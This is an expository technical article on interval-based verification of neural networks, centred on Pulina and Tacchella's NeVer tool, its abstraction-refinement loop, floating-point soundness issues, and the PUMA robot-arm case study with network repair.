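Each rule returns an interval that contains every result obtainable from numbers in the original intervals. So if an input x lies in the box we start from, its true weighted sum yⱼ lies in the interval for neuron j, σ(yⱼ) lies in the interval after that, and the final output lies in the last one. Pulina and Tacchella write the requirement as

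{ν(x) : x in X} ⊆ ν̃(α(X))

where X is any set of inputs, α(X) is the smallest box that contains them, and ν̃ is the interval version of the network. They call an abstraction with this property consistent, and the more common word is sound. If ν̃ returns an interval inside [l, h] for some box, no input in that box can break the output bound.

The argument works for any number of layers, because each layer's intervals are correct if the previous layer's are. *TorchLean* (2026) proves this in Lean, an interactive theorem prover, by induction over the nodes of the network.

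The reverse does not hold. An interval that extends past h may do so only because the calculation was imprecise.

### A worked example

Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

ν(x) = σ(2x) − σ(x), for x in [−1, 1]

The function is simple enough that we can find its range directly. It rises throughout the domain, from −0.150 at x = −1 to 0.150 at x = 1. Suppose we want to prove that the output stays between −0.4 and 0.4.

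The crude bound gives ±1. To do better, put the whole domain through the interval rules. Since 2x lies in [−2, 2], σ(2x) lies in [0.119, 0.881], and σ(x) lies in [0.269, 0.731]. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives

[0.119 − 0.731, 0.881 − 0.269] = [−0.612, 0.612]

This is still too wide, so we split the domain at 0 and bound the output on each half separately. For x in [0, 1], σ(2x) lies in [0.5, 0.881] and σ(x) in [0.5, 0.731], so the output lies in [−0.231, 0.381]. For x in [−1, 0], the same calculation gives [−0.381, 0.231]. The two halves cover every permitted input, so the output always lies in [−0.381, 0.381], which proves the bound of ±0.4.

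Further splitting brings the result closer to the true range:

| Equal pieces | Proved bound | Excess over the true range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.612 | 0.462 |
| 2 | ±0.381 | 0.231 |
| 4 | ±0.258 | 0.109 |
| 8 | ±0.202 | 0.052 |

Each step is exact, but the interval calculation overestimates the range because it treats the two uses of x as independent. The output could reach 0.612 only if σ(2x) took its largest value, which needs x = 1, while σ(x) took its smallest, which needs x = −1. The simplest example is x − x, which is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] the interval rules give [−1, 1].

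Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem, and it gets worse with depth. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, measured it on six networks. With input intervals 0.02 wide, plain interval arithmetic gave outputs averaging 4.70 wide for a network with three layers of 50 neurons, and about 1,089 wide for one with four layers of 1,024. When they instead stored each neuron's value as a formula in terms of the inputs and computed its interval from that formula, repeated uses of an input could cancel, and the average output widths fell to 0.62 and 1.20.

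Splitting works because the values taken by two uses of x cannot differ by much when x is confined to a short interval. For a robot arm, splitting quickly requires a lot of computation, because cutting each of six joint ranges into eight pieces produces 8⁶ = 262,144 boxes.

### Steps of width p

Pulina and Tacchella divide the weighted sums in the hidden neurons instead of the inputs. The PUMA network has three of these sums and six inputs, which are the joint angles.

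Their abstraction relies on the same slope limit of 1/4 as the sensitivity calculation. Over any distance p,

0 ≤ σ(r + p) − σ(r) ≤ p/4

Now cut the number line into steps of width p that start at the multiples of p. A weighted sum y falls in the step that starts at p⌊y/p⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. Since σ can rise by at most p/4 before the step ends,

σ(p⌊y/p⌋) ≤ σ(y) ≤ σ(p⌊y/p⌋) + p/4

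With p = 0.5 and y = 0.9, the step starts at 0.5. Since σ(0.5) = 0.622, the inequality puts σ(0.9) between 0.622 and 0.747. Its true value is 0.711. When y is an interval, its lower end gives the lower limit and its upper end gives the upper limit.

The curve is almost flat far from zero, so more steps there would add little. Wherever σ is at most p/4, the abstraction uses the interval [0, p/4], and wherever σ is at least 1 − p/4, it uses [1 − p/4, 1]. With p = 0.5, these tails begin at about −1.95 and 1.95. Eight steps and the two tails cover the whole number line, and each of the ten pieces replaces its part of the curve with a pair of constants.

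### Errors in the published formula

The formula in the 2010 paper needs two corrections. First, it applies σ to ⌊y/p⌋, the number of the step, instead of p⌊y/p⌋, the start of the step. With p = 0.5 and y = 1, the step number is 2, so the printed formula gives the interval from σ(2) = 0.881 to 1.006, which doesn't contain the true value, σ(1) = 0.731. A tool that used this formula could wrongly conclude that σ(y) never falls below 0.8 for y between 1 and 1.4. Pulina and Tacchella describe the abstraction as consistent by construction, which is true only with the factor of p, so the omission is probably an error in the text.

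The formula also has no case for an interval that reaches into both tails. Such an interval occurs in the worked example, where the weighted sum 2x ranges over [−2, 2] with p = 0.5. The correct result for that interval is [0, 1].

A third problem is that Pulina and Tacchella incorrectly state that a smaller p always gives an interval contained in the one from a larger p. For y = 0.9, p = 0.5 gives the interval [0.622, 0.747]. With p = 0.9, a new step starts exactly at 0.9, so the interval is [0.711, 0.936]. The first interval is narrower, but it isn't contained in the second because it extends below it.

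The cause is that steps of different widths start in different places. The tool divides p by 1.1 each time, so the new steps rarely line up with the old ones. If it halved p instead, every new step would fit inside an old one, and the intervals would nest except near the tails.

The method remains sound despite this error, because each abstraction contains the real network's outputs whatever the value of p, and a proof uses only one abstraction. However, refinement does not always tighten the bound. A slightly smaller p can loosen it for some inputs, although the intervals for individual inputs become narrow as p approaches 0.

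### Turning the abstraction into a question for a solver

Pulina and Tacchella's tool, NeVer (for "Neural networks Verifier"), passes the abstraction to an SMT solver called HySAT. *Efficient Solving of Large Non-linear Arithmetic Constraint Systems with Complex Boolean Structure* (Fränzle, Herde and colleagues, 2007) describes HySAT's method, which tightly combines a search over true-or-false choices with interval calculations. HySAT also accepts exponentials, but NeVer gives it only linear constraints.

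The 2010 paper outlines these constraints without listing them. A natural version has four parts:

- each joint angle xᵢ lies in its permitted interval;
- each weighted sum is yⱼ = aⱼ₁x₁ + … + aⱼₙxₙ + bⱼ;
- for each step, if yⱼ lies between kp and (k + 1)p, then zⱼ lies between σ(kp) and σ(kp) + p/4, with similar rules for the tails;
- the output c₁z₁ + … + cₘzₘ + d is below l or above h.

Here zⱼ is the neuron's output, and k is a whole number. The values σ(kp) are constants that NeVer can compute in advance, so every constraint is linear. If no numbers satisfy all four parts, the network is safe, because a real counterexample would satisfy them with zⱼ = σ(yⱼ).

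This version largely avoids the dependency problem because the same x appears in every weighted sum, so the solver can't use x = 1 for one neuron and x = −1 for another. It can still choose each zⱼ freely within one step, which introduces an error of at most p/4.

The paper's formal condition is stronger than necessary. It requires ν̃ to stay within [l, h] for every box inside the input domain. The whole domain is one such box, and in the worked example it can't give a bound better than ±0.612, however small p is. It is enough to check the condition for single points, or for any collection of small boxes that covers the domain.

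With p = 0.5, the four-part version shows that the output of the worked example lies in [−0.394, 0.378], which proves the bound of ±0.4 without splitting the inputs.

### The NeVer loop

A narrower bound may need a smaller p, which NeVer searches for automatically. NeVer takes a training set, the network settings, the thresholds l and h, a starting value for p and a refinement rate r. Pulina and Tacchella start with p = 0.5 and use r = 1.1. The program then works as follows.

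1. Train a network on the training set.
2. Build the abstraction for the current p.
3. Ask HySAT for an input that makes the abstraction break the bound. If none exists, stop and report that the network is safe.
4. Otherwise HySAT returns an interval for each input. Take the midpoint of every interval and run the real network on the result. If the output is outside [l, h], stop and report that the network is unsafe.
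5. Otherwise the counterexample counts as spurious. Divide p by r and return to step 2.

Suppose the worked example has to satisfy a bound of ±0.3. In the first round, p = 0.5 and HySAT might return the interval [0.8, 0.9]. On this interval, 2x lies between 1.6 and 1.8, in the step that starts at 1.5, so the first neuron's output is between 0.818 and 0.943. The second neuron's output is between 0.622 and 0.747. The difference can be as large as 0.320, which exceeds the bound.

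The real network returns 0.145 at the midpoint, 0.85, which is well within the bound. NeVer therefore reduces p to 0.5/1.1 ≈ 0.455 and tries again. The largest possible difference for the same interval is now 0.298, and the abstraction's output over the whole domain lies in [−0.261, 0.298]. HySAT finds no violation, so the loop ends with a proof.

One could skip the early rounds by starting with a tiny p, but this creates more steps and therefore more constraints, which severely slowed the solver in the PUMA experiment.

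### Triggered, not guided

The loop resembles counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), in which a spurious counterexample shows where the abstraction is too coarse and the program adds detail there. Pulina and Tacchella call their method counterexample-triggered (CETAR), because a spurious counterexample only triggers the refinement. NeVer narrows every step of every neuron by the same factor, wherever the counterexample was.

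In the worked example, dividing the input interval into four equal pieces proves an output bound of ±0.258, slightly too loose to establish ±0.25. Only the two outermost pieces fail. Splitting just those two, as a guided method would, gives six pieces and proves ±0.231, while splitting all four gives eight. The difference is small with one input, but with six, halving every joint's interval multiplies the number of boxes by 64, so it becomes important to leave most boxes unsplit.

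Triggered refinement is simple because it has one number to adjust and doesn't require identifying which neuron caused the spurious counterexample.

### Trusting the two answers

A "safe" answer is correct as long as the abstraction contains the real network's outputs, the constraints describe the abstraction correctly, and HySAT correctly determines that the constraints have no solution. The choice of p, the earlier rounds and the midpoint test can all be poor without making the answer wrong.

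HySAT is the hardest part to check by hand, and NeVer accepts its answer directly. *TorchLean* describes a more cautious approach. An outside solver may supply bounds, but Lean checks or recomputes them before accepting the theorem, so a bug in the solver can cause a proof to fail but can't make Lean accept a false theorem.

An "unsafe" answer is even easier to trust, since it comes with an input that anyone can run through the network.

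A midpoint that passes the test shows only that one point in HySAT's answer respects the bound. Suppose the worked example's output has to stay within ±0.1. The example is unsafe, because every x above about 0.448 gives an output above 0.1. If HySAT returns the interval [0.42, 0.46], the midpoint 0.44 gives 0.099 and passes. NeVer then treats the counterexample as spurious, although x = 0.46, in the same interval, gives 0.102.

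This mistake slows verification but doesn't make it unsound, because NeVer then refines the abstraction and never declares the network safe. Testing the corners of the box as well, or searching uphill from the midpoint, would find many of the missed counterexamples with very little extra work. If the abstraction's output interval for a box lies entirely outside [l, h], every input in the box is a real counterexample.

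### Whether the loop must end

If the network is safe with room to spare, the loop ends. At a single input, each neuron's abstract output is an interval at most p/4 wide, and the output weights scale these widths. The abstract output is therefore at most

(p/4) · (|c₁| + … + |cₘ|)

wide, and the true output is inside it. Let m be the distance between the network's true range and the nearest threshold. Once p is less than 4m / (|c₁| + … + |cₘ|), the abstraction can't reach a threshold, and a solver that answers correctly will find no violation. For the worked example with a bound of ±0.3, m is 0.15 and the output weights add up to 2 in size, so any p below 0.3 is certain to work. The loop got there earlier, at 0.455.

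The guarantee weakens as the margin shrinks. With a bound of ±0.15, the margin is about 0.00026, and p may have to fall to roughly 0.0005. Reaching that value takes more than 70 refinements at a rate of 1.1, and each refinement gives the solver a larger problem.

If an endpoint of the true output range equals a threshold, the loop never ends. Suppose h is exactly σ(2) − σ(1), the largest output of the worked example. The network is safe because the definition lets the output equal h. But the upper limit for σ(2x) is always slightly above its true value, so the abstraction exceeds h at x = 1 for every p. HySAT therefore always finds a violation, the midpoint test never confirms it, and NeVer keeps dividing p by 1.1.

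The algorithm may also fail to terminate when the network is unsafe. With the bound of ±0.1, inputs just below 0.448 are safe, but the abstraction violates the bound there for every p. If HySAT kept returning intervals from that region, the midpoint test would keep passing and the algorithm would continue. Nothing in the algorithm prevents this, though a solver is unlikely to do it forever.

So NeVer is sound, but it is not complete in the sense that it always finishes with a proof or a real counterexample. Pulina and Tacchella call it a "complete abstraction-refinement algorithm", but "complete" there can only mean that they have specified all its parts. NeVer's incompleteness is partly due to the shape of the activation function. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph consists of two straight lines. Guidotti, Demarchi and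 colleagues note in *Abstraction-based methods for the Verification of Neural Networks with NeVer2* that a verifier can handle each line exactly but can only approximate the logistic curve from outside.

In practice one would put a limit on the number of rounds and accept a third answer, "unknown".

### Rounding

The reasoning so far and the soundness argument in the 2010 paper both assume real-number arithmetic. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so they round after almost every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding occurs both in the verifier's calculations and when the network runs.

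The standard solution for the verifier's share of the rounding error is to round lower limits down and upper limits up. This makes the intervals slightly wider, but they still contain every exact result. For NeVer, this would apply to the constants σ(kp) as well as to the solver's arithmetic.

Outward rounding protects a proof about the network as a mathematical function, but the program that runs on the robot computes a slightly different function. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) attributes the difference mainly to the order of addition. With 64-bit floating-point numbers and rounding downwards, computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 is rounded to 2⁵³. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the correct answer, 1. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds contain the deployed program's result if they are computed in the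 same order and with the same precision, and that they can miss it if the order differs. Graphics processors and numerical libraries often change the order to save time.

These gaps have led to false proofs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found counterexamples to a verifier's robustness results for an existing trained network. Szász and colleagues built networks whose faults appear only under a particular precision or order of addition. Every verifier they tested missed at least one of these faults.

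Rounding errors seem to have little effect on networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray examined image classifiers with certificates that no change to the image below a certain size would alter the label. With 32-bit numbers, an open-ended search found false certificates, but only for changes of between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are much too small to matter. At the sizes people normally use, a search from the test images found none. Murray then added a million to the bias of every neuron in one classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. The certificates stayed the same because the two changes almost exactly cancel in real arithmetic, but the rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude. Of 9,549 certified images, at least 24 then had false certificates at the normal size.

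Rounding should shift the PUMA network's predicted position by far less than a nanometre, because a 64-bit operation has a relative error of about one part in 10¹⁶ and the network has 25 weights and biases of ordinary size. Proving the bound with thresholds a micrometre tighter than necessary would more than allow for this error. But the size of the error is an estimate, and a proof requires a guaranteed limit. Murray derives such limits for activation functions that a computer evaluates exactly, such as ReLU. These limits don't cover the logistic function, because evaluating it involves rounding, though Murray expects that one additional term would account for this.

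Interval arithmetic evaluates the activation function σ only at the ends of an interval, which is valid because σ never decreases. But when a program computes an increasing function, rounding may make the result decrease slightly. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use as an S-shaped function that takes less computation. In 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 for x = 15, and about 0.93749994 for an x that is 0.000003 larger.

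The computed SoftSign curve can fall where it should rise because x appears twice in the formula and the two roundings can shift the result in different directions. The usual formula for the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ʳ), uses its input only once, so the computed curve never falls as long as the program's exponential never rises when it should fall. That depends on the software, and Manino and colleagues note that the C language leaves the behaviour of its mathematical functions to each implementation. They also describe CORE-MATH, a library whose functions return the floating-point number nearest to the true value, which is enough to prevent this error in the exponential. An engineer who wants the proof to cover the running program therefore has to fix the mathematical library, the precision and the order of addition along with the weights.

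## The PUMA experiment: what was trained, checked and found

Pulina and Tacchella used NeVer to search for the narrowest interval that the PUMA network's predictions never leave. In every training example, the hand was within 0.35 m of the centre of the workspace. The narrowest interval they proved was ±0.575 m.

### The data and the network

Pulina and Tacchella simulated the PUMA with ROBOOP, a C++ robotics toolbox that implements the kinematics and dynamics of arms whose joints follow one another in a chain. From the simulation they collected 141 examples, each pairing six joint angles in radians with the hand's position in metres along one axis. In every example, the position lies between −0.35 m and 0.35 m, the range they considered safe, so they expected that the trained network would never predict a position outside it.

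The network has three hidden neurons, and training it for 500 epochs took 0.64 seconds. The program kept the weights from the epoch with the smallest total error. The cross-validation error was 0.024 m. Individual errors ranged from 0.03 mm to 12.3 cm, with a median of 2.0 cm, and the largest accounted for nearly a fifth of the mean squared error. The simulator adds no measurement noise, so all these errors come from the network and its training.

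### The six checks

Pulina and Tacchella started with thresholds of ±0.35 m and widened them whenever NeVer found a counterexample. Once they had a proof, they narrowed the thresholds again to find the tightest bound they could. They ran the checks on desktop PCs with 2.13 GHz Intel Core 2 Duo processors and 4 GB of memory.

| Thresholds (m) | Verdict | Rounds | Step width p in the last round | Total time (s) | HySAT's share (s) |
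|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 0.257 | 1.95 | 1.01 |
| ±0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 0.233 | 3.15 | 2.10 |
| ±0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 0.175 | 6.87 | 5.66 |
| ±0.575 | safe | 11 | 0.193 | 6.16 | 4.99 |
| ±0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| ±0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The values of p are calculated from the starting width of 0.5, which is divided by 1.1 after each failed round. The other figures are Pulina and Tacchella's.

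NeVer proved that the prediction stays within ±0.575 m and found an input that takes it beyond ±0.550 m, so the largest prediction is between 0.550 m and 0.575 m in magnitude. The proved interval is 64% wider than the intended one and extends 22.5 cm past it on each side. Pulina and Tacchella concede that this would not be very satisfactory in a practical application. Further checks could have narrowed the range for the largest prediction, but no method could prove a bound of ±0.550 m for this network, because the input NeVer found is a real counterexample.

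Each check used the same threshold on both sides, so the results don't show whether the network overshoots in both directions. It might exceed 0.55 m on one side and barely pass 0.35 m on the other, in which case separate thresholds would give a much tighter interval.

Combining the results also assumes that all six checks concern the same network. NeVer trains a network at the start of each run, and every row includes at least 0.67 seconds outside HySAT, about the time one training run takes. Training usually starts from random weights, so repeated runs can produce different networks unless the program uses the same random numbers each time. Pulina and Tacchella write about a single network, which suggests they got the same one each time, but they don't explain how.

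### Why some checks needed more rounds

The two widest bounds needed only one round because the first abstraction was precise enough. At ±0.575 m, the network's largest prediction is less than 2.5 cm from the threshold, so NeVer had to reduce p to about 0.193 before the abstraction was precise enough.

Real counterexamples existed from the start, but NeVer also took several rounds to reach the unsafe verdicts because it tests only midpoints. At ±0.350 m, seven midpoints passed before the eighth failed.

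Reusing results from other checks would have avoided much of this work. The first round at ±0.575 m led to an input for which the network predicts 0.484 m. That prediction is within ±0.575 m but outside ±0.350 m and ±0.450 m, so the input is a real counterexample to both tighter bounds, which NeVer took eight and nine rounds to refute.

### How a small average error can hide a large miss

The network's typical error is about 2 cm, but some of its predictions lie more than 20 cm outside the region that its examples came from. Cross-validation gives little indication of this. The largest error it recorded was 12.3 cm, and even at the edge of the region, an error of that size would have put the prediction at only 0.473 m.

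The main reason is that cross-validation tests the network on the same kind of pose that it trained on, whereas the proof covers every combination of joint angles in a box. Consider the made-up network

ν(x) = σ(2x₁) − σ(2x₂), for x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]

and suppose that the two inputs are never more than 0.5 apart in any training example. The two terms then largely cancel, and the output on the examples is never larger than 0.245 in either direction. At the corner x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, the terms reinforce each other and the output is 0.762. If the correct outputs on the examples match this formula exactly, a test on those examples will show no error at all, even though the network's output can be three times as large elsewhere in its domain.

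Choosing only poses with the hand near the centre can link a robot's joint angles in a similar way. Few such poses have the shoulder leaning far out and the elbow straight, but the box includes that combination.

Random sampling from the whole box would help only slightly, because a six-dimensional box has many corners and each takes up little of the volume. Suppose the largest outputs occur only when every joint angle is in a particular outer fifth of its range. That region fills 1/5⁶, or 1/15,625, of the box, so 141 random examples would have less than a 1% chance of including a point from it.

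Pulina and Tacchella give the true hand position for one of the network's large errors. The network predicts 0.484 m, but the hand is at 0.17 m in the simulator. This 31 cm error is about 13 times the root mean squared error and more than twice the largest error in cross-validation. The hand is actually well inside the safe region.

The inputs with predictions beyond 0.55 m are harder to interpret because Pulina and Tacchella don't give the hand's true position for them. The prediction is wrong by more than 20 cm if the hand is inside the region, but may be roughly correct if the hand is outside it.

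### The cost of precision

Pulina and Tacchella also tested whether starting with a precise abstraction would be better. HySAT had already verified the network at ±0.650 m with p = 0.5, and they repeated this check with steps 10 and 100 times narrower. HySAT translates each problem into true-or-false variables and clauses, which are conditions of the form "at least one of these holds". The steps per neuron in this table follow from the definition of the abstraction, and the other figures come from the experiment.

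| p | Steps per neuron, without the tails | Variables | Clauses | HySAT time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | about 175 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30.26 |
| 0.005 | about 2,670 | 50,774 | 443,400 | 96,116 |

All three runs gave the same verdict, but the last one took almost 27 hours.

The number of steps grows more than tenfold each time because the flat tails of the S-curve also start further out. They begin at about ±4.4 when p = 0.05, compared with ±1.95 when p = 0.5. The number of clauses grows by roughly 160 for each extra step per neuron.

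Pulina and Tacchella conclude that increasing the precision tenfold makes the encoding at least 100 times larger, and *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) repeats the figure. The figure depends on their measure of size, which multiplies the number of variables by the number of clauses. The number of clauses increases by factors of about 12 and 15, so the formula grows by much less than a factor of 100.

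The solving time grows much faster, by factors of more than 200 and then more than 3,000. One reason is that HySAT must rule out violations for every combination of steps in the three hidden neurons. With eight steps and two tails per neuron, there are 10³ = 1,000 combinations. At p = 0.05 there are about 5.5 million, and at p = 0.005 about 19 billion. HySAT can eliminate many combinations at once, but narrower steps still give it more cases to consider.

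Faster solvers can reduce these times. Kuper noted in 2016 that iSAT3, the second of HySAT's two successors, was on average 10 to 100 times faster than the first. Even with a hundredfold speedup, the most precise check would still take 16 minutes for a bound that the coarsest abstraction proved in 0.13 seconds.

### Why it pays to start coarse

Starting with a coarse abstraction lets NeVer settle easy checks immediately and stop at the first value of p that works. Harder checks go through several failed rounds, but most of those take little time.

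We can estimate how long the rounds take from the timings. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.05, the solving time grew by a factor of 233. If it grew at a steady rate, each division of p by 1.1 would make the next round about 25% longer. Eleven rounds starting at 0.13 seconds would then take about 5.6 seconds, close to the 4.99 seconds that HySAT took at ±0.575 m. The estimate is too high for the unsafe bounds, perhaps because HySAT can stop as soon as it finds a violation.

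By this estimate, the ten failed rounds at ±0.575 m together took about three and a half times as long as the final one. Starting at p = 0.193 would have avoided them, but nobody knew in advance that this value would work. Starting at a cautious p = 0.05 would probably have taken about 30 seconds, six times as long as all eleven rounds.

A faster refinement rate would reduce the number of failed rounds but could make the final precision finer than necessary. Halving p each time gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and by the same estimate those three rounds would take about 4.3 seconds in total. The refinement rate makes little difference for a network this small.

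All six checks together took less than 20 seconds, including training. Leave-one-out cross-validation would take about 90 seconds, because it needs 141 training runs of 0.64 seconds each. In this experiment, proving a bound on every prediction took less computation than estimating the average error would.

### Whether the network is a controller

Pulina and Tacchella's description of the network as a controller has persisted. The 2019 literature review *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* includes NeVer among methods for verifying control software.

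In their lecture slides *Abstraction-based verification of neural networks*, Goubault and Putot distinguish a network that approximates a function, for example to predict how a machine will respond, from one that controls the machine. The PUMA network is of the first kind, because the experiment doesn't use its predictions to move the arm.

A prediction could still affect safety if other software relied on it. A motion planner might use the network to predict where a set of joint angles would put the hand, and reject the pose if the prediction was outside ±0.35 m. At the input where the network predicts 0.484 m and the true position is 0.17 m, the planner would reject a harmless pose. This would be inconvenient, but it would not put the hand anywhere dangerous.

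The dangerous error is the opposite one. If the hand would really be at 0.50 m and the network predicted 0.30 m, the planner would approve the pose. An output bound of ±0.35 m does not rule this out, because 0.30 m is within the bound. The planner needs a different property:

for all x in I: if |f(x)| > 0.35, then |ν(x)| > 0.35

where f(x) is the hand's true position. The PUMA network has had no training for this task, because none of its 141 examples shows a pose with the hand outside the region. Making the network safer by Pulina and Tacchella's definition could even make it worse for the planner, since a network that never predicts a position beyond 0.35 m would never cause the planner to reject a pose.

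The experiment also covers only one of the hand's three coordinates. Keeping that coordinate within ±0.35 m confines the hand to a slab 70 cm thick, but the hand can still be anywhere the arm can reach within that slab. Confining it to a box would require predictions and bounds for the other two coordinates.

### The missing input domain

Pulina and Tacchella don't give the six intervals that make up the PUMA network's input domain, though NeVer must have used them, because it passes the domain to HySAT in each check. They also omit the network's 25 weights and biases and the training examples, so a reader can't repeat the six checks from the paper alone.

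Without the intervals, we don't know which joint angles the ±0.575 m bound on the network's predictions applies to. A bound over a few degrees of movement in each joint would be far less useful than one over the arm's full range.

The domain also affects how well the verdicts reflect the network's accuracy. Pulina and Tacchella may have used the smallest box around the training examples. Such a box can include poses with the hand outside the safe region, so some counterexamples may be correct predictions.

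The experiment may instead have used the full range of every joint. If the chosen coordinate is horizontal and measured from the arm's central axis, an accurate network would predict positions well beyond 0.575 m when the arm is fully extended to 0.878 m. The "safe" verdict at ±0.575 m would then prove that the network is wrong by about 30 cm for some poses.

Later work often makes the domain explicit. For example, *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) formally assumes that each input lies between −M and M, with a fixed M for each input. A lower and upper bound for each of the six inputs would have been enough to specify the PUMA's domain.

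### A function with a known formula

Kuper found the case study odd because adding vectors gives the hand's exact position without machine learning. She wanted to see the method applied to a task that would be hard without a neural network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Kuper later had a professional interest in such tasks because, according to *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017), her group at Intel Labs sponsored and worked with the Stanford researchers who developed the verifier Reluplex.

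The network's errors are a good reason not to use it on a real robot. They are typically 2 cm and sometimes more than 30 cm, while the formula is exact for the simulated arm.

The objection is weaker when the experiment is treated as a test of verification, and Kuper herself said it didn't necessarily mean anything was wrong with the method. NeVer's proof uses only the network's weights, the input domain and the thresholds, not the correct position, so it would work the same way if the training data had come from measurements of an unknown process. The known formula also let Pulina and Tacchella measure the 31 cm error.

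Kuper's other objection, to the size of the experiment, seems more serious. She compared the PUMA network's 141 examples of six numbers each with a beginners' tutorial on handwritten digits, which uses 60,000 examples of 784 numbers each. A method that works on a network with three hidden neurons may be impractical for the larger networks people want to use, and the timings at small values of p suggest that this one would be.

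Pulina and Tacchella could prove the network safe only for the wider bounds. NeVer found a counterexample for the region that they originally considered safe, so her statement that they could prove the network safe is too favourable.

### The case for the study

Pulina and Tacchella presented the experiment as evidence that their approach was feasible. They wrote that neural networks were, with some exceptions, confined to systems that had to meet only the lowest safety integrity levels, which industrial standards use to grade the reliability of safety functions. They attributed this to a lack of effective ways to assure safety. They aimed to show that NeVer could handle networks of realistic size and help a designer automatically establish, or at least improve, a network's safety.

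The experiment supports the claim that automatic verification was possible. On an ordinary desktop computer, NeVer proved a bound over a continuous domain with six inputs and found violations that were unexpected given the error estimate. The designer had to choose only the domain, the thresholds and a few settings, and did not have to prove anything by hand.

The claim about realistic size is harder to accept. In a 2018 survey, Leofante and colleagues, including Pulina and Tacchella, credited the 2010 study with showing that verifying neural networks was more than a theoretical possibility. They said its main limitation was that the early methods handled only tens of activation functions and the encoding hardly scaled to the deep networks in use by then.

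Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella (2020) explain in *NeVer 2.0* that NeVer could use any solver that combined true-or-false reasoning with linear arithmetic, not only HySAT. The measured times therefore partly reflect the solver available in 2010, although a different solver would still have had to handle the growing number of steps.

*NeVer* (2011), a journal article by Pulina and Tacchella, describes the tool at greater length and reports results on several case studies. According to the 2019 review of control software, the networks in that article had three layers and at most 64 inputs, which is more than ten times as many as the PUMA network has. Extra inputs add terms to each weighted sum, but only extra hidden neurons add S-curves for the solver to divide into steps.

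## Repairing an unsafe network with failed counterexamples

A spurious counterexample violates the bound in the abstraction but not in the real network, so it only slows verification. Pulina and Tacchella also use it for what they call repair, in which they add the input to the training set and train a new network. In their best result, adding two inputs tightened the PUMA network's proved bound from ±0.575 m to ±0.355 m, which is only 5 mm beyond the range of the training examples.

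### Why these inputs may be weak spots

Pulina and Tacchella reason that a spurious counterexample is an input that would break the bound if the network were less precise. The step width p determines how much less. At a single input s, the abstraction's output interval is at most (p/4)(|c₁| + … + |cₘ|) wide. If it reaches above the threshold h, then

ν(s) > h − (p/4) · (|c₁| + … + |cₘ|)

so the real output can't be far below h. The lower threshold works the same way.

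For the worked example ν(x) = σ(2x) − σ(x), with a bound of ±0.3 and p = 0.5, the formula guarantees only that the real output exceeds 0.05. But the abstraction breaks the bound only for x between 0.75 and 1 and for x below about −0.97, where the real output is always at least 0.138 in magnitude. That magnitude never exceeds 0.150 for any input, so every spurious counterexample gives a real output close to the network's maximum or minimum.

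An extreme output may be correct, because the hand may be far out. Such an output is more suspect in the PUMA network, because all 141 training labels lie within ±0.35 m. An input with a prediction near 0.5 m is probably far from every training example, where the data constrain the network least. Adding that input to the training set with its correct label should change the fit more than adding another example among the existing ones.

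### Correct labels from the simulator

In the first experiment, Pulina and Tacchella ran one round of the loop at ±0.575 m and took s₁, the midpoint of HySAT's answer. This is the input with the 31 cm error, where the network predicts 0.484 m and the hand is at 0.17 m. They added s₁, labeled by the simulator, to the training set and trained a new network. They then repeated the step with a second input, s₂. For comparison, they trained ten control networks in each round, each with one random input, also labeled by the simulator, in place of the chosen one.

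| Training set | Tightest proved bound (m) |
|---|---|
| 141 original examples | ±0.575 |
| original + s₁ | ±0.4 |
| original + one random input (ten networks) | ±0.47 to ±0.6 |
| original + s₁ + s₂ | ±0.355 |
| original + s₁ + one random input (ten networks) | ±0.4 to ±0.56 |

No control did better than the chosen input in either round. If the choice made no difference, the chosen input would come first out of eleven about 1 time in 11, and would do so in both rounds about 1 time in 121. The result is reasonable evidence that the choice matters, though it comes from a single sequence of two inputs.

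The size of the effect is less certain. The second-round controls also had s₁ in their training sets, and their bounds ranged from ±0.4 to ±0.56 m. The first-round controls, trained without s₁, had bounds from ±0.47 to ±0.6 m. The ends of the two ranges differ by only 7 cm and 4 cm, so the fall of 17.5 cm after adding s₁ was probably due in part to a lucky training run.

Correcting the network at s₁ unsurprisingly helps, since s₁ is a real counterexample to the intended bound of ±0.35 m. The verifier is useful here because it found s₁ without being given the correct output for it.

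Correct labels are harder to get outside a simulation. With a real arm, someone could move the joints to the chosen angles and measure where the hand ends up, if the pose is safe to try.

### Labels from the network itself

The automated version does not use the simulator. Whenever a midpoint is spurious, NeVer labels it with the current network's output, adds it to the training set, trains a new network and divides p by 1.1. The loop still stops when it finds a real counterexample.

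| Thresholds (m) | Verdict | Rounds | Total time (s) | Training (s) | HySAT (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | unsafe | 11 | 9.50 | 7.31 | 1.65 |
| ±0.400 | unsafe | 7 | 6.74 | 4.68 | 1.81 |
| ±0.425 | unsafe | 13 | 24.93 | 8.74 | 1.52 |
| ±0.450 | safe | 3 | 3.11 | 1.92 | 1.10 |

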